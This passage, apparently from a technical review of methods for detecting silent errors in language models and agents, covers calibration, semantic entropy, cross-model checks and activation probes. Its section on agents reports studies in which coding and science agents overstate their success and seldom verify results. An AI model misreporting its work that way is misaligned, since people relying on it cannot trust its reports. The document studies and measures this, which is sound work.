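BASC's guarantee covers the gap between confidence and agreement, and it no longer holds under a distribution shift. Agreement can be much higher than accuracy when a model repeats the same mistake, as the models in the radiology study did on many of their high-risk errors. A developer can restore the guarantee by refitting BASC on questions from the new conditions, without needing experts to label them, but repeated mistakes would still get high confidence.

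### How a constant score can look well calibrated

Some trained models come close to the constant score described earlier, which is well calibrated but ranks nothing. Finlay and colleagues also tested a simplified version of CoCA, a method that asks for confidence only before the model reasons. On the maths problems, the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.508. Its results on all four sets fit a model that states about 80% every time:

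| | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy minus 0.805, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| GPQA | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

The 80% figure was nearly right for maths but badly wrong once the questions changed. At the usual 80% cut-off, almost every wrong answer on SimpleQA would count as a silent failure.

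Temperature scaling can have a similar effect. Hedna and colleagues applied it to the stated confidence of Llama 3.2 3B, which was right 57.6% of the time. The best-fitting temperature was 17.6, which moved every confidence figure into the range from 44% to 56%. ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.047, and the usual count of confident errors fell to zero because no answer reached 80% any more. But AUROC stayed at about 0.50, so users would have learned nothing about which answers were wrong. A count of confident errors therefore also needs to be reported with AUROC.

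A model with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence gets a Brier score of a × (1 − a), and a useful confidence method should score lower. SECL scores slightly lower than this baseline on the two Llama models (0.241 against 0.244 and 0.222 against 0.229), but higher on Gemma (0.254 against 0.250) and Phi (0.251 against 0.223). The comparison is a little harsh on SECL, because the baseline requires knowing the model's accuracy and SECL does not. CALIBER clearly beats the baseline on TriviaQA (0.170 against 0.245 for the larger model), but does much worse than it on SimpleQA (0.214 against 0.047).

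### Judging a claim of good calibration

A reader assessing such a claim first needs to know which shifted data the developers used. Success under one shift is weak evidence of success under another; BASC clearly helped with new languages but hardly at all with new maths problems. It also matters whether developers used labelled answers from the test conditions to fit a temperature, choose a setting or pick the best training checkpoint. If they did, the result is closer to a test without a shift. Finlay and colleagues, for example, chose their checkpoints by the results on the maths test, which makes their method look better on maths than it should, but not on the other three sets.

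The result also has to come from the model people will use, because the same kind of temperature correction roughly halved OLMo's ECE under shift but raised Llama's by 40%. The models in these studies had at most 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. A new model version or prompt needs a new test, because a correction fitted to the old scores may not suit the new ones.

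An ECE is best compared with the uncorrected ECE from the same study. Damani and colleagues sort answers into 10 bins of equal width, and Zollo and colleagues into 12 bins with equal numbers of answers, so an ECE of 0.08 may reflect different degrees of miscalibration in the two studies.

Finally, the claim should include accuracy and discrimination, measured on the shifted data before and after the correction. Jin and colleagues report accuracy, which shows that Mistral lost 8 points, but they do not report AUROC, so readers cannot tell whether CALM makes wrong answers easier to pick out. The number of right and wrong answers behind an AUROC also matters. Finlay and colleagues used a version of GPQA with only 198 questions, and a model that gets 5% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions right supplies only about 216 right answers to rank against the rest.

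## Choosing a warning signal for an answer or a task

Rescaling a score or moving its cut-off does little to improve a poor ranking, so the main measure for comparing warning signals is AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. Compute also matters, because some signals come with the answer, while others require generating it ten times.

### Signals in a single answer

Pandey and colleagues tested the cheapest signals on Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters. Apps typically show its answers to users directly, with no moderation on a server and no larger model to fall back on. The auditors compared five signals on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K):

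| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the written reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Hedging and stated confidence combined | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Stated confidence failed because it hardly varied. It was close to 99% both on a large set of factual questions, where the model got roughly 29% right, and on a smaller set, where it got 43% right.

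The hedging score compares expressions of doubt with expressions of checking in the model's reasoning. The same researchers had earlier found this score more informative than length in reasoning models that run on servers. In Apple's model, it added no information beyond length in any of three statistical tests.

Length was useful only for maths, perhaps because the model writes more when a problem is hard. Results from other models also vary. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models on five sets of questions, and length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one of them. Althoubi attributes the variation to the answer format, such as multiple choice or free text. A developer who relies on length should therefore retest it whenever the type of question changes.

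Users see only the finished answer. The auditors' classifier using the 15 visible features had an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible version reached 0.57. Both were reliably below 0.60, which the auditors had chosen as the lowest value at which a filter might be useful. The same analysis gave between 0.54 and 0.64 for three other small models, so the problem is not unique to Apple's model. The audit did not test whether people notice cues that these features miss.

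### Token probability and the model's own verdict

Token probability requires no extra computation where the interface provides it. With slightly more computation, a developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the word "True" as the score. In several studies described below, both signals did better than chance but usually worse than sampling.

The meaning of a token probability can change with the model's settings. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off but less likely to be right when it was on. A developer who turned reasoning on and kept the old cut-off would have let through the answers most in need of checking. Turning reasoning on changes the reference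 conditions even if users and their questions stay the same, so the signal needs to be tested again.

### Comparing the meanings of several answers

Consistency sampling is simple when answers are numbers or options. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" look different but agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem by measuring disagreement between meanings:

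1. The system asks the model the same question ten times with random sampling.
2. A language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The system calculates p, the share of answers in each group. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and a simpler version just counts them.
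4. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the groups.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80, using natural logarithms. Ten different meanings give the maximum, log 10 = 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting such errors, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.35 for the 7–2–1 split.

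Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the model's own verdict and 0.69 for entropy calculated from exact wordings. It also needs no labelled examples, which is an advantage after a shift, when a classifier trained on old examples may fail, as the study's own classifier did on new datasets.

Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement about which differences matter. When the researchers asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave only the year and others gave the full date. The method put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

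Long answers need an extra step because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Researchers split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated new answers to those questions and compared them with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but it requires several questions and several answers for every sentence or so of text.

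Semantic entropy targets only one kind of error, which Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulation*, a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, the model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. They warned that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

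### What a five-sample check gains and loses

Pandey and colleagues turned consistency sampling into a working safeguard for Apple's model. It generates five answers and declines if they disagree too much, with a cut-off chosen on separate questions. They tested it on 103 factual questions. Scaled up to 1,000 questions, the results are:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Without the check | With the check |
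|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 427 | 233 |
| Wrong answers given | 573 | 49 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 718 |

The check removed over nine tenths of the wrong answers (about 524) and nearly half of the right ones (about 194). Declining 718 questions at random would have left about 120 right and 162 wrong answers, so the check did far better than chance.

The check withholds 194 right answers along with 524 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if one wrong answer does more than 194 ÷ 524 = 0.37 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A medical app would easily meet that condition, but a quiz app might not. Quiz users may also abandon an assistant that declines seven questions in ten. Generating five answers also uses more battery and takes longer, although a device can generate them in parallel.

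The remaining answers still need care, because 49 wrong out of 282 is an error rate of 17%. That rate is based on only 29 answered questions, 5 of them wrong, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 35%.

On 76 questions with a false premise, the check cut confident made-up answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. A check that declined every question would have cut them to zero, and this one also declined ordinary factual questions at a high rate, which suggests that part of the drop came from a general tendency to decline.

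The audit covered one vendor's model, and the auditors did not record which version they tested. The audit also compared different types of question rather than the same task before and after a shift. The five-sample check could therefore perform much better or worse when conditions change, depending mainly on whether the model's new errors vary between samples.

### When every sample repeats the mistake

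Sampling gives no warning when a model repeats its mistake, as often happened in the radiology study. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 had the same meaning. They then tested how well each signal separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions:

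| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The model's own verdict | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Of the three signals, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary between samples but the worst at detecting self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors falls below 0.5 because their entropy is close to zero by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain. Asking the model to judge its own answer takes less compute than sampling and detects these errors better, though still not well.

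Self-consistent errors may also make up a growing share of all errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Qwen and Llama families, all from 2024. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated semantic entropy on four newer small models. On trivia, its AUROC ranged from 0.75 for Gemma 3 to 0.88 for Llama 3.2. Qwen3's AUROC was 0.84, but many of its answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. No cut-off can separate answers that share the same score. If 40 answers in 100 have zero entropy and 8 of those are wrong, even the strictest cut-off that still accepts some answers leaves an error rate of 20%. Phillips and colleagues found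 a similar limit with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where entropy could not bring the error rate down to 15% without declining nearly every question. Adding a probe that reads the model's internal activations lowered the minimum error rate.

Small differences in the output layer can also help identify confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors in instruction-tuned models persisted when the researchers sampled ten more answers. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the entropy of the output layer had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73. This entropy depends on how the model spreads the probability left over from the leading token. If the leading token has 95%, the entropy is 0.20 when one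 other token has the remaining 5%, and 0.39 when 50 other tokens have 0.1% each. Ten samples will often miss these other tokens. But measuring the entropy requires access to the probabilities of all tokens.

Written reasoning makes repeated mistakes more common among the errors that remain. Althoubi measured this with a *collision index*, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a question are the same:

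C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of those that gave answer a. If a model gives six wrong answers, four identical and two unique, C is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5) = 0.4. Althoubi asked each question eight times. The average index was higher with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons, which covered two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of maths problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on graduate-level science questions. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

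Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%. A developer who turns reasoning on therefore gets fewer wrong answers, but each remaining wrong answer is more likely to pass a consistency check.

In multiple-choice questions, samples may agree partly because the model tends to pick a certain position in the list. Althoubi cites Ding (2026), who found that the accuracy of majority voting fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled. A tester can shuffle the options between samples and compare the content of the chosen options. If the model tends to pick option B regardless of its content, the samples will then disagree.

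### Distraction, other models and outside sources

Random sampling leaves the question unchanged, so it may not disturb a stable mistake. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, instead try to talk the model out of its answer. For each option it did not choose, they add a distractor to the prompt, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is", followed by that option. Other distractors ask whether the answer could be a different one or insert a misleading sentence into the text that the model has to classify. The method measures two reactions:

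- μ is the sum of the model's confidence in each answer to which it switched, divided by the number of distractors.
- δ is the difference between the original confidence and the average confidence with distractors.

It combines them into a reliability score, λ = (1 − μ) ÷ δ, adding a tiny constant to δ to prevent division by zero. It then rescales λ to a range from 0 to 10 and multiplies the original confidence by 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(λ − α))). Labelled examples determine α and β.

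Suppose a model is 95% confident and faces four distractors. It switches its answer once, with 80% confidence, and keeps it three times, with 87% confidence on average. Then μ = 0.80 ÷ 4 = 0.20, the average confidence across all four is about 85%, δ is 0.10, and λ is 8 before rescaling.

Across six models and seven classification tasks, CaliDist lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 23% to 7%. Answers that stayed the same despite the distractors were also much more likely to be right. However, λ can be higher for a less stable answer. If a model switches its answer every time with an average confidence of 94.9%, μ is 0.949, δ is 0.001 and λ is 51. A model that never switches but drops to 85% confidence has a λ of only 10. A developer should therefore also check the number of switches. CaliDist needs a fixed list of options, and it learns α and β from labelled examples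 of each task, so a new task requires new labels.

Asking a different model is often more effective, because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Tan, Sun and colleagues found that only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score on this difference. They took two answers from each of five small models and calculated

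total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of all the models

If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, sampling that model alone gives an uncertainty of 0.02. If their average similarity to the answers from the whole group of models is 0.30, the total uncertainty is 0.70, which includes the disagreement that sampling one model misses.

Ten answers from the mixed group gave a higher average AUROC than ten answers from one model on every dataset. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A second model can help even if it is less than half the size of the first. The method works best when there is one right answer. Models often disagree on summaries because a text can have many good ones.

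Models can also make the same error, as the three voting models in the radiology study sometimes did. After Pope Francis died, any number of models trained before his death would have agreed that he was still pope. Only a source newer than their training data could expose that error, so questions about facts that change need a search rather than more samples.

A source check should look for a passage after the model has answered, using the question as the search query. Searching with the answer may turn up text that supports the mistake. A second model can then judge whether the passage implies the answer, which is the same kind of comparison that semantic entropy makes between samples. The check fails if the source is out of date or concerns someone else with the same name. The radiology study used a different method, supplying documents before the model answered.

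### Agents that report success

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. It fails silently when it wrongly reports success. The person who receives the report may see only a statement that the work is done, with no answer to check.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before the work, with access to the existing code, and again afterwards, with access to the proposed change. Another agent, told to search for bugs in the change first, gave a third estimate.

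| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

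Every estimate was far too high. Among estimates made after the work, Gemini's had the largest gap, with a predicted success rate of 77% and an actual rate of 22%. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, even though the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. GPT's measured AUROC was 0.62, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75.

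Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% before the work, because the agent doubted that it could find the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing tidy code, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

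Searching for bugs gave the best calibration for every model. Reviewers that searched for bugs gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of the failed tasks, compared with 72% for ordinary reviewers. The search cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task against $0.23. But it lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures, so a developer could have achieved the same effect by rescaling the ordinary estimates. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates about two to four times as much on failures as on successes, which suggests that the search found real problems, though the sample is too small to be sure.

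Confidence estimates made during a task were no better as a warning. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have cut off tasks that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

The ownership bias described earlier does not explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Both models were also overconfident about each other's work. Agreement between agents was a poor safeguard too. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

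### Using the whole record of a task

Consistency sampling takes a lot of computation for agents. Sampling five times at each of 40 steps takes 200 generations instead of 40. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that asking the agent about its own uncertainty is often the only practical method, because of this extra computation and because many commercial interfaces don't provide token probabilities. At each step, Matsnev has the agent give one figure for its confidence in its next action and another for how incomplete the user's request seems. If the request seems too incomplete, the system makes the agent ask the user for details. A single low figure could not show whether the agent should be cautious because the task is hard or ask a question because the task is unclear.

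Matsnev tested this on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The measure was F1, which rewards asking about unclear requests and penalises unnecessary questions. Average F1 across five models was 73% higher with two confidence figures than with one. The method catches only failures that start with an unclear request. An agent that misunderstands a complete request may still report two high figures.

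Where token probabilities are available, a developer can also use the record of every step. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their method Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It calculates 48 features from the record, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level in the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learns from labelled tasks how to convert these features into a probability of success. The version in this table keeps only the most useful features:

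| | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Token probabilities from the last step alone had AUROCs of 0.70, 0.61 and 0.60, so the earlier steps contain useful information. An agent may choose the wrong tool early and then become confident in a conclusion that follows from it. On HLE, however, the ranking barely improved, so most of the gain came from lowering confidence in general.

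How well HTC handles a shift depends on how similar the new tasks are to its training tasks. After training on simple factual questions, it worked as well on HotpotQA as a version trained on HotpotQA. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and tested it on HLE, its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. But its AUROC was the same as after training on HLE, so its ranking was just as good, and a developer with some labelled HLE tasks could have corrected its confidence scores. Moving from simple factual questions to GPQA also made the ranking worse, with an AUROC of 0.63 instead of 0.71.

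Training on a wider range of tasks improved calibration. On GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, a version trained on seven other datasets had a lower ECE than a version trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.65 against 0.69).

The information an agent receives also affects how well it judges its own work. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had agents find and run specialist scientific models, for example to predict the structure of RNA molecules. Some agents received only the task, and others also received instructions ranging from the name of the right specialist model to a full procedure. When agents had to predict their own scores, they overestimated them on average. More information reduced the overestimate, most sharply when agents had the full procedure. It also raised their scores and lowered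 the cost. Letting agents reason in writing made almost no difference to the overestimate. Moving an agent to a workplace with poorer documentation may therefore make its reports of success less reliable, even if the tasks stay the same.

Asking agents to check their work had little effect. When Wiedmann and colleagues told them not to submit an answer without convincing evidence, the share of runs that compared results with a reference rose only from 19% to 22%. About three quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer. When the researchers supplied a tool that scored the work against the true solution, the share that compared results with a reference roughly tripled and the overestimates shrank sharply. No real system has such a tool, because building one requires already having the answer. The closest substitute is to have the agent run its method on similar tasks with known answers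 and report its score on them along with its claim of success.

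## Reading the model's internal activations for errors

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, known as activations or hidden states. A probe uses one of these lists to estimate whether the model's answer is right. If the activations contain signs of an error that don't appear in the answer's wording, the token probabilities or repeated samples, a probe could catch failures that would otherwise be silent.

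### Building a probe

1. The developer collects the model's own answers to questions with known answers.
2. A comparison with the answer key labels each answer right or wrong.
3. The developer runs each answer through the model and records the activation at one layer and one token. In Gemma 2 2B, this is a list h of 2,304 numbers.
4. Logistic regression learns a weight for each number. The probe's estimate is P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))), where w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant.
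5. The developer repeats this at other layers, picks the best layer on a second set of questions, and measures AUROC on a third. All answers to one question must stay in the same set, or the probe can score well by recognising the question.

The choice of token matters a great deal. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are their AUROCs for Mistral 7B on trivia, on maths and on Winobias, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns:

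| | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

For Llama 3 8B, the probe's lead over the lowest token score was much smaller on TriviaQA (0.83 against 0.79) and maths (0.95 against 0.89).

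A probe reads the model's activations every time the model answers, so only someone who runs the model can use one. The probe adds almost no computation at run time. For Gemma 2 2B, it takes about 2,300 multiplications, while the model takes roughly two billion for each token. Finding the answer within a long response can take more computation; Orgad and colleagues used another language model to do it. Training probes is also manageable for large models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends saving activations to disk, after which ordinary processors can evaluate the probes.

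Customers of a closed model can have a different model read its output. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) trained probes on a small model to predict which lines would need repair in code written by much larger models. The probes' Brier score was about a fifth better than the score from always predicting the average repair rate. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark errors directly in the text, without probes. Their detector with 0.6 billion parameters found errors in maths solutions better than a general reasoning model with 32 billion.

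### Whether probes read errors or shortcuts

A probe can score well by learning a general sign of error, which would still work after a distribution shift, or by learning shortcuts that happen to work on its training questions but would fail after the shift.

Orgad and colleagues tested for a general sign of correctness by training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general sign because the probes rarely did better than the token scores, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a skill.

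Even the scores above 0.5 overstated how well the probes worked. When a probe ranked wrong answers above right ones on a new dataset, the researchers counted its AUROC as if they had reversed the ranking, so 0.40 became 0.60. A developer without labels from the new conditions wouldn't know to reverse the ranking.

Length and the form of the answer are obvious shortcuts for a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds a third, the difficulty of the problem. Difficulty could explain why a probe placed at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything, reached 0.76 on TriviaQA. Like the question-only probe described earlier, a probe that measures only difficulty can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

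A probe may also detect the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built test cases in which that judgement was wrong. The probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This seriously limits their use for catching silent failures, many of which are wrong answers that the model endorses.

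A model's activations may contain no general sign of error. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must contain that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness. In the extreme case of the Pope question, a model without web search produces the same activations for the same prompt before and after Francis's death, so a probe must give the answer "Francis" the same score whether it is right or wrong.

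### A probe that carried over between sets of factual questions

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, argue that earlier probes failed to generalize because of their labels and simplicity. They trained probes only on TriviaQA and tested them, without retraining, on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. The PopQA questions are about obscure people and things.

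To change the labels, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and recorded the activation at that word. The probe had to predict whether the added word was accurate, as "True" is after a right answer and "False" is after a wrong one. Each answer appears with both words, so the probe can't predict the label from the answer's length or style alone.

They also replaced logistic regression with a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can learn combinations that a weighted sum can't. The table compares this probe with two others. One is linear discriminant analysis, the strongest linear method on TriviaQA, trained on the same labels. The other is a neural network trained in the ordinary way, on right and wrong answers without an added word.

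| AUROC | New labels, neural network | New labels, linear | Ordinary labels, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| HaluEval, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| HaluEval, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| PopQA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
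| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

On the two new datasets, the new labels added about 0.05 on average and the neural network about 0.04. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe was better on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts. But switching to the new labels also moved the reading position to the added word, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the labels.

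The new labels may not remove shortcuts either. Suppose short answers are right 70% of the time and long ones 30%. Length alone doesn't predict whether the added word is accurate, but length and the word together do, because "True" after a short answer is accurate 70% of the time. A neural network can learn that combination. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might be using a similar shortcut.

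The result from Bhandari and colleagues also contradicts Orgad and colleagues less than it seems to. All three datasets test factual recall, and Orgad and colleagues had already found some transfer between factual recall tasks. Orgad and colleagues mainly objected that transferred probes rarely beat token scores, but Bhandari and colleagues compared their probes only with other probes.

Some PopQA labels were wrong, which may have lowered the scores. Requests for clarification, for instance when several people shared a name, made up 21.7% of Llama's PopQA responses, and the automatic comparison marked them as wrong answers.

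Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and staff have time to check the 200 with the lowest probe scores. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, they would find this many errors:

| AUROC | Errors found among the 200 checked |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 60 |
| 0.57 | 75 |
| 0.68 | 102 |
| 0.74 | 117 |
| 0.90 | 167 |

With an AUROC of 0.74, the probe finds nearly twice as many errors as checking at random, and it is well worth using because it takes little compute. But 183 of the 800 unchecked answers would still be wrong, so a high score is no reason to trust an answer. With an AUROC of 0.57, the probe finds only 15 more errors than checking at random.

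### Code in a new programming language

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write programs and then judge, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. The models were poor judges, so the researchers tested which signals could predict whether a verdict was right. They trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the other two, with no problem appearing in both training and testing.

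Besides an ordinary probe, the researchers used two causal methods, both based on the part of the activation that controls the verdict. To find it, they copied a small part of the activation from one program's run into another's, and used training to adjust which part they copied until the second run gave the first one's verdict. The part they kept has six dimensions. A *value probe* reads those six numbers directly. *Counterfactual simulation* copies them into the runs of 16 other programs and measures how consistently those runs give the original program's verdict, which takes 16 more passes through the model.

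| AUROC for the verdict | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods kept most of their accuracy, and the value probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average. Random six-dimensional parts of the activation scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the benefit came from finding the right part, not just from using fewer dimensions. For gpt-oss, neither causal method reliably beat the ordinary probe.

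Changing the type of task lowered scores more. When Campos and colleagues trained on algorithm puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, all three trained methods fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 for Qwen3-Coder, which means they tended to give wrong verdicts slightly higher confidence than right ones. Token probability scored 0.55. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the ordinary probe scored 0.52, and the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as token probability at 0.67. For gpt-oss, all scores were between 0.48 and 0.61.

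The researchers also predicted whether the program itself passed its tests. The causal methods had no advantage on this task, and token probability's score fell by less than 0.01 when the language changed. In a new language, token probability did as well as the probe for gpt-oss (both 0.69), but the probe was still slightly better for Qwen3-Coder (0.79 against 0.76).

Most of this success came from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, AUROC in a new language fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method. A probe that read Qwen3-Coder's activations before the model had written any code scored 0.89 in the original languages, the same as one that read the finished program. Such a probe can help a team decide which problems need testing, but not which of several candidate programs for the same problem to keep.

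### Comparing a probe's answer with the model's

The probes described so far predict whether an answer is right. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained probes to predict the answer itself. They gave 16 open models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked for the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed on every trial, so the models could not have learned them in training. When a model named the wrong word, the probe still identified the right one from the model's activations 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words.

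The researchers turned this into a warning signal:

score = probe's confidence × (+1 if probe and model agree, −1 if they disagree)

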